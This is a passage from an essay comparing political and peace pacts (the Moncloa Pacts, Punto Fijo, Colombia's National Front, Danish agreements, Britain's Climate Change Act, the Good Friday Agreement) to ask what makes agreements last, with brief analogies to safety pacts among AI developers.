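The left accepted a limit on pay. Each employer's wage bill could grow by up to 20 per cent in 1978, or 22 per cent including promotions and seniority. The agreement also set a target of 22 per cent for average inflation that year, so pay would follow expected price rises instead of past ones. A 22 per cent rise would preserve workers' purchasing power if inflation fell to the target, but they would lose about 6 per cent of it if inflation stayed at 30 per cent. The parties therefore agreed that the limit could be reconsidered if prices rose by more than 11.5 per cent in the first half of the year. They also recommended sharing at least half of each increase equally among a firm's workers, which favoured the lowest paid.

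Under the agreement, a firm that exceeded the limit would lose government credit and tax benefits. If union demands had caused the excess, the firm could also get permission to dismiss up to 5 per cent of its staff. The agreement had no comparable penalty for a government that delayed its reforms.

In return the government promised a more progressive income tax, a permanent wealth tax, 60 billion pesetas for unemployment insurance and a school-building programme. A separate political agreement, printed with the economic one in *Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (Presidencia del Gobierno, 1977), promised greater freedom of the press, assembly and association. It also gave detainees the right to a lawyer, narrowed the reach of military courts, and decriminalised adultery and the sale of contraceptives. The parties benefited too, because it provided them with state funding in line with their election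 results.

The political agreement is dated 27 October. On the same day Congress, the lower house, endorsed the economic agreement with a single vote against, according to the press report *Felipe González*. The parties were still negotiating on 17 October, although some accounts date the vote in Congress to that day. The Senate endorsed both agreements on 11 November. The two chambers accepted responsibility for the legislation that the agreements required and urged the government to do its part, but neither vote turned the promises into law.

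González told Congress that everyone had given something up and that the pact was not the Socialist programme. Other speakers were less gracious. De la Cuadra's *La izquierda y la derecha se definen ante el pacto económico* describes each party claiming credit for the parts it liked and distancing itself from the rest. Letting rivals do this may make a pact easier to defend to their supporters, but it also gives them excuses to abandon it later.

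### What happened next

Some leaders had more authority over their followers than others. Comisiones Obreras, the largest union, backed the agreement although it had opposed any limit on wage increases. Most of its leaders were also communists, and Araya Gómez describes those with positions in both the union and the party as a bridge between the workers and the government. González had signed the agreement, but the UGT, the union close to his Socialists, opposed it. Both unions were growing quickly, and Redero San Román estimates that each enrolled between 1.5 and 2 million workers after becoming legal in 1977. Spanish leaders therefore had less freedom to compromise than the English and Swedish leaders had.

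Suárez had promised Congress that the government would honour the agreement in full. But according to Araya Gómez, it soon became clear that the measures favouring employers were going ahead without those favouring workers. By December the magazine of Comisiones Obreras was complaining that the government had imposed the pact's burdens and ignored its progressive side. The pact had a commitment problem because workers could hold down their pay at once, while reforms needed months of legislation, so the left had to make its concessions before it got the reforms in return. The Senate had agreed to monitor compliance, and the government published its own account of the first three months of the political programme, but neither measure could force a slow ministry to act.

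Consumer price inflation nonetheless fell, from 26.4 per cent in the year to December 1977 to 16.5 per cent in the following year. The wage limit probably helped, but the agreement also slowed the growth of the money supply, and the two effects are hard to separate. Unemployment kept rising, and the pact did not bring industrial peace. Redero San Román dates the end of the wave of protest to the second half of 1979.

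The political results lasted longer. Seven members of Congress had already begun drafting a constitution when the talks opened, and two of them, Fraga and the Catalan nationalist Miquel Roca, signed the economic agreement. Congress also passed an amnesty law during the talks, by 296 votes to 2. The political agreement made some temporary changes until the constitution could replace them, and several of the freedoms it promised reappeared in the constitution, which the king signed on 27 December 1978. Quintanilla Navarro (2010), in *El ángulo ciego*, an essay opposed to repeating the pacts, also describes the political measures as anticipating what the constitution later established. The pact gave the people who had to agree on a constitution some practice in making concessions to each other, though it did not create the constitution itself.

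### Crises without settlements

Burton and Higley's four original cases all ended in a settlement, so comparing them can show what the successes had in common but not how often the same conditions led to no settlement. This is even harder to judge because *Elite Settlements and the Taming of Politics* (1998) defines settlements as sudden, deliberate and "lasting" compromises, so a bargain that soon collapsed would not count as a settlement, even a failed one.

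Higley and Burton's 1988 paper partly answers this objection, because it also examines countries that did not settle. These cases show that a crisis does not produce a settlement by itself. In France in the early 1870s, after defeat by Prussia and the bloody suppression of the Paris Commune, moderate monarchists and moderate republicans might have compromised. The plan was to give the throne to the childless Comte de Chambord, and then to the heir of a rival royal line. Chambord refused the limited monarchy on offer, in a dispute over the national flag, and in 1875 the National Assembly established a republic by one vote. Spain's Second Republic faced an economic crisis and ended in civil war.

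The French example also shows how hard the theory is to disprove. The republic of 1875 lasted 65 years without a forcible seizure of power, yet Higley and Burton class it as unstable. They cite a failed coup in 1889, further plots in the 1890s and the speed with which much of the elite abandoned the republic in 1940. Their definition of instability covers attempted coups and even coups that informed people merely expect. By that standard Spain was also unstable in February 1981, when armed Civil Guards stormed Congress, yet Higley and Burton count the negotiations after Franco's death as a settlement. They also wrote that unified elites, once formed, had so far lasted everywhere, with the Philippines as a possible exception, but Venezuela's later broke down.

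Structural critics doubt that leaders' bargains matter as much as the interests and resources behind them. Kevin Neuhouser asked in the title of a 1992 article whether Venezuela's stability came from an elite settlement or a class compromise. A country with oil revenue can satisfy several classes at once, whether or not its leaders are skilful. *Beyond Institutions* (Kelsall and vom Hau, 2020) describes a related approach by the economist Mushtaq Khan, who distinguishes it from the study of elite pacts. Khan looks at the power of organised groups to start a conflict or survive one. New rules help weak groups only if those groups are organised well enough to demand what the rules promise them. The Moncloa Pacts offer some support for this view. The wage limit depended on the unions even though they took no part in the negotiations, and workers had trouble getting the promised reforms.

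Higley and Burton accept that the wider society limits what leaders can do, but they reply that no particular social conditions reliably produce a settlement. By about 1600 all eight of the early Western nation-states they examined had substantial towns and commerce, but only England and Sweden settled before the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Industrialisation later transformed most of the others without uniting their elites. This is good evidence against the idea that economic development brings political peace. It is weaker against Khan, whose argument is about the balance of organised power. Higley and Burton's own theory also depends on that balance, because it requires a conflict that nobody can win. Their best evidence that leaders matter as well is Chambord's refusal, since the monarchists had a majority in the Assembly and a plan that might have worked.

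## Why did some pacts between parties outlast the crisis while others decayed?

Leaders who make a pact in a crisis have to keep it after the danger has passed. Parties in Venezuela and Colombia made pacts in the late 1950s as their countries emerged from military rule. Colombia's pact ran for its full term, while Venezuela's party system collapsed in the 1990s. Danish parties routinely make pacts, in calm years as well as bad ones, and very rarely break them. Nearly all the British MPs who voted on the Climate Change Act in 2008 supported it, but the Conservatives now promise to repeal it.

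| | Venezuela: Punto Fijo Pact | Colombia: National Front | Denmark: multi-party agreements | Britain: Climate Change Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terms** | Accept election results, share office | Alternate the presidency, divide posts equally | Change agreed policy only if every signatory consents | Keep emissions within legal limits |
| **Left out** | Communists | All other parties | Different parties each time | Almost nobody in 2008 |
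| **How rivals saw compliance** | Public results and appointments | Public results and appointments | Groups in which signatories follow the policy | Yearly reports by an independent committee |
| **Cost of breach** | Risk of another dictatorship | Breach of the constitution, risk of renewed violence | Loss of partners for later deals | Defeat in court, but no penalty for repeal |
| **End** | Voters abandoned the main parties | Gradual phasing-out from 1974 | Expiry, replacement or exit at an election | Still in force in December 2026 |

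### Sharing office in Venezuela and Colombia

Venezuela's dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez, fled in January 1958. On 31 October, before the presidential election, leaders of three parties signed a pact at Puntofijo, the Caracas home of Rafael Caldera. Caldera led COPEI, a Christian democratic party, and the other signatories came from Acción Democrática (AD) and the Unión Republicana Democrática (URD). They promised to accept the result whoever won, share office, follow a basic common programme and resist any attempt to restore dictatorship. Rómulo Betancourt of AD won the election and became the first Venezuelan president chosen by universal suffrage to complete his term.

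The promise to share office made it easier for parties to keep their promise to accept election results, because a losing party with ministers in the government still had something to protect. URD left the coalition within a few years in a dispute over Cuba, but the rest of the bargain held. When Caldera narrowly won the 1968 election, AD handed over the presidency.

Oil revenue paid for much of this cooperation. AD and COPEI relied on it to reward their supporters with jobs and favours, and when revenue fell sharply in the 1980s, they had much less to share. In the repeated game, if the payoff from mutual restraint falls from 3 to 2, while temptation stays at 5 and conflict at 1, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the pact rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Parties that kept the pact when revenue was high may then no longer be patient enough to keep it.

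But the Venezuelan system fell because AD and COPEI lost their voters, not because either party cheated the other. Neither could guarantee that its voters would stay. In February 1989 a sudden rise in petrol prices and bus fares set off riots. Caldera, who had hosted the signing in 1958, ran for president in 1993 under a new party and won. Hugo Chávez won in 1998 after campaigning against both of the old parties.

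Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives had fought each other on and off for more than a century. The murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in April 1948 set off riots in Bogotá, and violence spread across the country. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla later overthrew the Conservative president, Laureano Gómez, who went into exile in Spain. Gómez and the Liberal Alberto Lleras Camargo negotiated the National Front there in 1956 and 1957, and voters approved it in a referendum in December 1957. In its final form, the pact required the two parties to take turns in the presidency for 16 years and divide government posts equally.

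Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives had tried sharing power before the National Front. In 1946 President Mariano Ospina Pérez, a Conservative, gave the Liberals half of the ministries and provincial governorships. The Liberals walked out in February 1948, and three weeks later Ospina replaced them with Conservatives. The parties revived the arrangement after Gaitán's murder, but the Liberals left again in May 1949. Either party could end that arrangement at any time, whereas the National Front's rules were in the constitution. But the constitution doesn't fully explain why the Front lasted longer, because by 1958 both parties had also lived through a decade of killing and a dictatorship that shut them out of power.

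The National Front had a known final period, when a pact should be most likely to fail. The two parties alternated the presidency for four terms, starting with a Liberal. By 1970 the Liberals had used both their turns, yet they let the Conservatives have the last one. They probably did so partly because they expected to go on sharing power. The parties had agreed in 1968 to keep dividing posts until 1978, four years after open competition for the presidency resumed, and to give the losing party some role after that. The Liberals also had little reason to prefer the main challenger in 1970, Rojas Pinilla. Power-sharing ended in 1986, when President Virgilio Barco, a Liberal, offered the Conservatives only a small part in government.

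### How Danish parties bind one another

Minority governments are more common in Denmark than in any other parliamentary democracy (Christiansen and Nielsen, *Successive Minority Governments*, 2022). Recent ones have served full terms and passed many substantial reforms, although minority governments elsewhere have a reputation for being weak and short-lived. Danish governments do this through *politiske forlig*, agreements in which the government and enough other parties to form a majority settle a policy before parliament debates the bill. Danish parties have set defence policy this way since 1960.

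Each signatory normally has a veto over changes for as long as the agreement lasts, according to Christiansen's *Politiske forlig og deres påvirkning af det danske demokrati*. Signatories also join groups that follow how ministers carry out the policy. A party can cancel an agreement, but the cancellation takes effect only after the next general election. If other parties agree on a change without one of the signatories, that change also has to wait for an election.

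This delay removes most of the reward for a surprise exit. A party that follows the exit rule gains nothing before the election, and its partners have time to prepare and to complain to the voters.

No court enforces these agreements, and neither the constitution nor parliament's rules of procedure mention them, yet Christiansen describes breaches as extremely rare. The number of agreements probably helps. There were 115 in force in February 2021, so a party that broke its word on pensions would soon need the same partners for a deal on defence or the police. Those partners could punish it by leaving it out of later deals while keeping the existing ones, which is a much milder and more believable threat than permanent conflict.

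An opposition party that signs an agreement with the government gives up a possible election issue in return for concessions and a veto. Christiansen and Seeberg (2016), in *Cooperation between counterparts in parliament*, examined opposition criticism in parliament and the media before and after 325 agreements made between 1973 and 2003. Agreements were more likely when the opposition was criticising the government, and criticism fell once the parties had signed.

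It is harder to say how often these agreements survive a change of government. The best available figures are in Christensen's *Forligsparlamentarismen, ministerstyret og centraladministrationen*, which uses the finance ministry's lists of agreements in force. Of 67 agreements from 2001–10 that were in force in 2011, 34 remained in 2016, 30 in 2021 and 28 in 2023. About 42 per cent lasted all 12 years, through several changes of government. About half disappeared in the first five years, but only six more did in the next seven.

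These counts don't show how often parties broke their promises, because an agreement can also leave the list when it expires or when the same parties replace it, and the ministry defines "agreement" loosely. A party that enters government automatically joins the agreements already in force, so a change of government can even add a signatory. Agreements within one political bloc are more fragile, because they can lapse when the signatories lose their majority.

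About one in five of the agreements in force in 2021 had an end date. A Danish commission on democracy wanted all of them to have one, so that parliament and outside groups would get a regular chance to reopen the policy. Christiansen would leave the choice to the parties. An end date gives organised opponents something to prepare for, and some parties may refuse to make a painful concession in return for a promise that will soon expire. But Christiansen sees a case for reopening agreements in fields that change quickly, and AI is one of them.

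Short terms suited William III's revenue because it was a benefit that Parliament could refuse to renew. But when a limit on conduct expires, it no longer binds anyone, so a pact might make its limits permanent and only its benefits renewable.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain's consensus on climate change came from competition between the parties rather than a negotiated deal. Two campaigners at Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, drafted a climate bill in 2005. David Cameron became Conservative leader that December and took up the cause to improve the party's image. He published his own draft bill in September 2006. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) cites a former aide who recalled that David Miliband, the environment secretary, did not think Labour could be the only major party against a bill. In the Commons vote in October 2008, 131 Conservatives supported the Act and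 five opposed it.

The Act required Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050. Theresa May's Conservative government raised this to net zero in 2019, so the country may emit no more than it removes. Governments also have to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, 12 years in advance and produce plans capable of meeting them. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports on progress every year. Ministers must respond to its reports but can reject its advice. Cameron had wanted a committee with the power to adjust the targets, but the Labour government refused.

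Courts have enforced the duty to plan under the UK's Climate Change Act. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that a Conservative government's plan for the sixth carbon budget was unlawful because it lacked detail, and in May 2024 it also rejected the revised plan. The Act therefore makes it hard for a government to keep the targets while neglecting them, but it can't prevent a government from openly abandoning them, because any parliamentary majority can repeal it.

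In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Her party argued in *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) that the Act forced ministers to adopt policies that raised energy bills and drove industry out of Britain, while emissions elsewhere kept rising. Carbon Brief replies that the Act leaves the choice of policies to ministers. Theresa May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*).

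Badenoch also argued that Britain could not tackle climate change alone if other countries did nothing. AI developers make the same argument against slowing down alone. The argument has become weaker for climate change, since 69 countries now have framework laws similar to Britain's, up from four in 2008. But a domestic pact against a global danger still has a real weakness, because its signatories bear the burden themselves while much of the benefit depends on people who haven't agreed to it.

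The Act was still in force in early December 2026. On 24 June the Commons voted 329 to 93 to approve the seventh carbon budget, which requires a cut of 87 per cent by 2040. Every Conservative who voted opposed it, as did all six MPs who voted from Reform UK, a populist party to the Conservatives' right, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 for a motion regretting the budget, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

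In September the Conservatives dropped a bill to abolish both the Act and the committee, just before it was due to be introduced. In *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, Heylings hoped the party had changed its mind but conceded that the reason may have been procedural. The bill's sponsor had just joined the party's front bench, and the procedure was meant for backbenchers.

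The party has since hardened its position. On 27 November Badenoch announced that every Conservative candidate at the next election must sign a "covenant" that includes repealing the Act (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*). The covenant applies to winning candidates for as long as they sit as Conservative MPs (Conservative Party, *Candidates Covenant*). Badenoch has bound her party, much as Schelling advised bargainers to bind themselves, but she did so to escape an earlier commitment.

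The Conservatives can't carry out the promise yet. Labour held 403 of the 650 seats in the Commons in June 2026, and the next election is not due until August 2029 (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*).

How the Act came about helps explain why the consensus did not last. Venezuelan and Danish parties gave each other something in return for restraint, and could take it back. In 2008, by contrast, Labour and the Conservatives each won public credit for supporting the Act. Once that credit mattered less to the Conservatives, Labour had nothing it could withhold to keep their support.

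### Laws that build their own support

The political scientist Eric Patashnik has studied what happens to reforms after they become law. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, he summarised the main lesson of his book *Reforms at Risk* (2008): "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted." The coalition behind a reform often breaks up after it wins, while the losers still want their old advantages back. A reform is more likely to survive if people and firms reorganise their affairs around it and would then lose if it were reversed.

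Two American reforms in Patashnik's book illustrate the difference. In 1978 Congress began to let airlines choose their own fares and routes, and it later closed the agency that had controlled them. Airlines rebuilt their networks to suit the new rules and new competitors entered, so the industry soon no longer fitted the old system. In 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks in return for lower tax rates. That reform left Congress as free as before to grant tax breaks and did little to weaken the lobbies that wanted them, so Congress gradually added new tax breaks.

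Voters can protect a law in the same way. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to defend Medicare, their new public health insurance. They did. Some of the programme's sponsors had also hoped it would lead to coverage for other groups, but it did not.

Britain's climate policy has gained supporters of this kind. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* cites a business-backed study that put employment in the net zero economy at 1.1 million and its economic value at £105 billion in 2025. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* claims that companies have announced over £90 billion of private investment in clean energy since July 2024. The CBI (2026), the employers' federation, said clear and consistent targets were critical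 for such investment.

The Conservatives promised repeal anyway. A likely reason is that few people depend on the Act directly. A pensioner would notice the loss of Medicare at the next hospital visit, but a wind farm with a long-term contract could go on earning if Parliament abolished carbon budgets. Households see their energy bills every month but may never have heard of a carbon budget. The investments may still matter more to a government carrying out the repeal than to an opposition promising it.

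Experience in the United States suggests a similar gap between promise and action. Ragusa, in Econlib's *Undoing Past Policies*, argues that even a party in control of Congress finds it surprisingly hard to repeal its opponents' laws. But a temporary benefit can still lapse even if it has many beneficiaries, because its opponents can wait for it to expire and don't need the votes to repeal it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress expanded several welfare programmes, and many people expected the new benefits to become permanent, but they expired. Congress later cut many of the programmes further.

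Investment also depends on confidence that the law will last. *Quest for durability* describes politicians trying to persuade companies to make long-term investments in unproven technologies such as carbon capture. Each company has good reason to invest if it expects the policy to survive, and the policy is more likely to survive if many companies invest. This is an assurance game, so a credible threat of repeal can deter investment even before an election. Danish agreements reduce the problem because the opposition has often signed them too, so companies can plan beyond the current government.

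A law on AI would gain the same protection if developers, insurers and testing firms built their businesses around it.

### The price of leaving rivals out

A pact is easier to negotiate with fewer parties, since each added party with a veto can block deals the others would accept. Venezuela's Communists had helped organise the resistance to Pérez Jiménez, but the three parties that signed the Punto Fijo Pact left them out. Including them would have made it much harder to win over business and the army, which could have overthrown the new government. As a result, a group with some claim to have won democracy had no share in running it. Many Communists joined a guerrilla war in the 1960s, which they lost.

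Colombia's exclusion went further, because the constitution reserved office for the Liberals and Conservatives. Other politicians could be elected only by running under one of those labels. Rojas Pinilla's movement, ANAPO, did this and went from 6 seats in the lower house in 1962 to 26 in 1964. In 1966 about 60 per cent of the electorate did not vote for president. In 1970 the authorities declared the Conservative Misael Pastrana Borrero the winner over Rojas Pinilla, whose supporters alleged fraud.

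Critics of the National Front say that closing off legal politics in this way fed Colombia's guerrilla insurgencies. The charge is persuasive for the M-19, which drew some of its members from ANAPO and took its name from the date of the disputed election, 19 April 1970. It is less clear for the FARC, which formed in 1964. Armed peasants were fighting the government before the pact, and the Cuban revolution inspired guerrillas in countries that had no such arrangement. Exclusion probably gave the FARC an argument and some recruits, but it did not create the conflict. To its credit, the National Front largely ended the violence between Liberals and Conservatives.

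Danish parties leave rivals out of particular deals but not out of the whole system, so they get the advantages of a small negotiation with fewer of the drawbacks. According to Christiansen's figures, only 15 of 105 agreements made between 2019 and 2021 included every party, but 83 included parties from both political blocs, and even the party that signed least often joined 31. A party left out of one deal can expect to join another, so it has less reason to attack the system. Exclusion affects people outside the parties more. The commission on democracy complained that parliament and outside organisations become involved in a bill too late, after the signatories have settled its main terms.

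Britain's case shows that broad support at the start does not solve the problem permanently. Reform UK did not exist in 2008, but by October 2025 it led the opinion polls while promising to scrap net zero. The Conservatives then had to compete for voters with a party that had never supported the Act. Storey reported in *Tory candidates standing in next general election must pledge to leave ECHR* that when Badenoch announced the candidates' covenant, the Liberal Democrat leader called it a "Farage pact", after Reform UK's leader.

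Chávez and Rojas Pinilla had also gained by campaigning against a pact they had not joined. When established rivals agree to hold back, they give outsiders an opening, and the signatory that loses most to a newcomer has the strongest reason to quit. A safety pact among today's frontier developers would have the same weakness if a company outside it began to catch up. The Danish custom of bringing each new governing party into existing agreements is one remedy, but it works because that party needs the other signatories' votes, and an AI company would need a comparable reason to join.

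## What do peace settlements show about what makes agreements last?

Civil-war settlements are a hard test of whether rivals can commit themselves. An army that disarms while its enemy does not may be destroyed, whereas a political party that keeps a pact while its rival cheats may lose office but can usually fight the next election. There have been enough of these settlements for researchers to compare them statistically.

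*The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) reports that between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. Walter argues that civil wars are harder to settle because the sides have to share one country and eventually one army, and must give up their own forces before any neutral police or courts exist to protect them. States can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, so a state whose rival cheats may be no worse defended than before.

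Disarming in small steps is still dangerous, because at some point a side can no longer defend itself, and its enemy need only wait for that moment. Robert Mugabe, then a rebel leader in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said he would rather have the rebels control the army and let the white leader Ian Smith have every seat in parliament than win a majority and let Smith keep the army. An AI developer that pauses training is less vulnerable because it can start again, unless its rival gains a decisive lead during the pause.

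### Guarantees from outside

A third-party guarantee is a promise by an outside body to punish whoever breaks a pact or to protect whoever keeps it. Walter examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, and counted a settlement as successful if it stopped the war for at least five years. All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. Of those 35 wars, 24 never reached serious talks, so a fairer comparison is with the 11 that did. Two of those 11 ended in a successful settlement.

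The two exceptions were Yemen's settlement of 1970 and Colombia's National Front of 1958. The rivals in both countries had no organised armies of their own to disband. In Colombia, armed peasants did most of the fighting and the national army mostly stayed out of it. The National Front therefore didn't need an outside protector, as most civil-war settlements do.

Walter thought a guarantor needed its own reason to keep the promise, enough force to punish a violator and some visible sign of resolve, but did not need to be neutral. Britain sent 1,200 Commonwealth troops to Zimbabwe in 1979 and stationed them with the rebels at their assembly points, while white Rhodesians were somewhat reassured by their belief that Britain favoured them. In Sudan in 1972, the guarantee was little more than a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, but the settlement gave the south its own government and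 half the places in the army's southern command. Walter inferred that strong arrangements inside a country can partly make up for a weak guarantee, although six cases are too few to establish this.

How she classified the cases also helps explain why every guaranteed settlement in her data lasted. She counted very large foreign forces as a guarantee if they brought peace, which makes part of the result true by definition. Lebanon's 1976 agreement counts as a success, although historians usually date the end of its civil war to 1990. Chad's 1979 settlement counts as having no guarantee, although three African countries had promised a peacekeeping force, which failed to arrive on time. If both were counted as failed guarantees, five of seven guaranteed settlements would have lasted, compared with two of the ten others. The difference is still large, but guarantees would no longer seem almost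 certain to work.

Outside powers may also choose to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway. Walter tested for this in two ways. First, she looked only at the 17 wars with serious talks, and the correlation between guarantees and success fell only from 0.84 to 0.78. A war's length and death toll were no longer related to success, which fits Zartman's view that pain leads rivals to negotiate but does not make a deal last. She then studied the negotiations, where the sides often settled their political differences first and argued longest about security. In Uganda in 1985, the sides agreed on a new army and a shared government, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force and nobody carried out the deal.

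These tests cannot rule out that guarantors picked the most promising negotiations. Britain and Canada, for example, may have stayed out of Uganda because they expected the deal to fail. In *Window for Peace*, Dwyer (2017) found no systematic study of how guarantees come about.

In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter extended the data to 1992 and separated the decisions to negotiate, to compromise and to carry out the terms. Walter concluded that groups would carry out a settlement if they had both outside protection while they disarmed and a guaranteed share of power in the first postwar government. Ogutcu Fu (2020) argues that a foreign power can also undo a settlement it is unhappy with by promising its ally support in a new war. For AI developers, the obvious guarantor is a government, but a government that wants more capable AI for its own purposes might be unhappy with a safety pact.

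### Peacekeepers and hard cases

Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, found evidence of the opposite selection problem, that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is less stable. She studied 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars. War returned in 42 per cent of those without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of those with them, but this small difference may understate the peacekeepers' effect because they tended to get harder cases. They went to 11 per cent of the wars that ended in outright victory, after which peace is usually most stable, and more than 78 per cent of those that ended in an informal truce. If they were choosing easy cases, a formal treaty should also have made them more likely to come, but it did not.

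Fortna therefore estimated the risk that peace would collapse at any given time, allowing for ten other factors, including how the war ended, how long it lasted and how many people it killed. After 1989, when peacekeeping in civil wars became common, the risk was 68 per cent lower while peacekeepers were present. It was 84 per cent lower when Fortna also credited them with peace that lasted after they left. For the whole period since 1947, the risk was 32 per cent lower while they were present, a difference that could have been due to chance.

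The estimate of 68 per cent is based on only 51 periods of peace, and its margin of error runs from about 4 to 89 per cent. The method also can't account for anything Fortna did not measure, such as how much the two sides wanted peace. But her data probably miss some brief ceasefires that collapsed without peacekeepers, which would make peacekeeping look less useful than it was.

In Fortna's results for the period after 1989, unarmed observers reduced the risk of war by 81 per cent and lightly armed forces by 86 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for missions authorised to impose peace by force. Only the result for lightly armed forces was statistically significant on its own. These results are evidence against Walter's view that only peacekeepers backed by a promise to use force could help end a war. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* also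 questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. Nicaragua's 1989 settlement, one of Walter's six successes, had the support of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers.

One explanation is that many former enemies are in an assurance game and mainly need to see that the other side is holding back. Another is that observers and lightly armed forces need both sides' consent, and rivals who consent may already be less likely to fight. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

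In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna found that stronger agreements lasted longer after wars between states. Sceptics argue that strong agreements merely reflect good prospects for peace, so she allowed for factors that affect those prospects, such as the balance of power and how decisive the victory was. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

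Later reviews broadly support these findings but differ in confidence. A 2021 review by Walter, Fortna and Lise Howard found strong statistical evidence that peacekeeping works, although all three were assessing a literature they had helped to build. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) also associates peacekeeping and outside monitoring with longer peace, but notes that very few ceasefires between states had explicit guarantees. Fortna compared only 48 ceasefires and warned that their provisions tend to work together, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

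### Sharing power

Power-sharing gives former enemies guaranteed places in the institutions that govern them. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Peace was likely to last longer when the agreement shared power in more of four areas: political office, regional self-government, the armed forces and economic resources. A side that loses an election may still control a region or have officers in the army, so it has less reason to treat the loss as a threat to its survival. But rivals who already trust each other may also find it easier to agree on all four.

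Carrying out the promises also seems to matter. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, examined 16 agreements to share or divide military power and found that peace was significantly more likely to last if the parties carried out those terms in full. Accepting former enemies into the army is risky, so doing it may show that a side means to keep the peace. Lasting peace may also make full implementation possible, because the parties can't finish carrying out a settlement that collapses early.

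Fontana (2020) repeated a later study by Hartzell and Hoddie with new data and found that commissions, which earlier work had overlooked, were important to long-term peace. By contrast, Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, found that power-sharing did not prevent new conflict, and that the way a war ended affected whether a country adopted it. According to Johnson, more than two-thirds of settlements since 1990 have included some form of power-sharing, yet scholars still disagree about which terms help. This makes power-sharing harder to test, because there are few recent settlements without it for comparison.

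The political scientist Monica Toft raised a more basic objection in 2010, arguing that civil wars were less likely to restart after one side had won, especially the rebels, than after a negotiated settlement. Fortna's figures partly support this. Across the whole period, victory reduced the risk of another war by about 85 per cent, but the effect after 1989 was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Walter accepted that a quick victory can result in fewer deaths than a settlement. But rivals in a stalemate cannot win quickly, and more fighting might not produce a winner. Toft also thought settlements could last longer if they reformed the security forces and threatened violators with real punishment, which is close to Walter's remedy.

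### Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement

About 3,500 people died in three decades of conflict over whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, wanted it to stay, and nationalists, who were mostly Catholic, wanted it to join the Republic. On 10 April 1998 the British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's parties reached the Good Friday Agreement. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) opposed it. In referendums that May, 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland and 94 per cent in the Republic supported the agreement.

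The Good Friday Agreement created an elected assembly in Northern Ireland in which important decisions needed support from both communities. The First Minister and deputy First Minister, one from each side, had equal powers, and neither could stay in office without the other. Ireland gave up its constitutional claim to Northern Ireland, and Britain accepted that a majority there could vote to join the Republic. Imprisoned members of paramilitary groups that kept their ceasefires could be released within two years.

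Disarmament was harder to arrange. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the main armed group on the nationalist side, would not give up its weapons before the new institutions existed, and many unionists did not want to govern with its political ally, Sinn Féin, while the IRA was still armed. The agreement required the parties only to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years. An independent commission, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, would verify the disarmament.

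The shared government took office in December 1999. The IRA had not handed over any weapons by February 2000, so Britain suspended the government. In May the IRA agreed to let two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari of Finland and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, inspect some of its arms dumps, and the government returned. Two one-day suspensions in 2001 gave the parties more time to negotiate. The IRA first put weapons out of use that October, but a year later allegations of IRA spying led to a suspension that lasted until May 2007.

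The IRA finished disarming in September 2005, more than five years late. De Chastelain's commission confirmed it, and a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister also witnessed it. The DUP had demanded photographs, which the IRA saw as humiliating and refused to allow. Independent witnesses let the IRA disarm without a public display of surrender, although the DUP was not satisfied at first. In 2007, after Sinn Féin had also accepted the police, the DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, took office alongside Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness.

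The agreement survived suspension because suspension took away only one of its benefits. Power passed to ministers in London, so there was no power vacuum to make either community rearm. The former prisoners stayed free, police reform continued, and the British and Irish governments kept the parties talking. Politicians who lost their posts could get them back by making a deal. Suspension was milder than grim trigger, which punishes permanently, and it left an agreement the parties could return to, but it also punished parties that had kept their promises.

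The collapse of Northern Ireland's government was not always a penalty for a breach. In 2007 Britain gave up its power to suspend the government, but the two leaders must hold office together, so either side can still bring it down by withdrawing its leader. Sinn Féin did so in 2017 and the DUP in 2022, and Northern Ireland had no fully working government for about five of the seven years from 2017. Violence did not return on its former scale, so the agreement has kept the peace much better than it has provided stable government.

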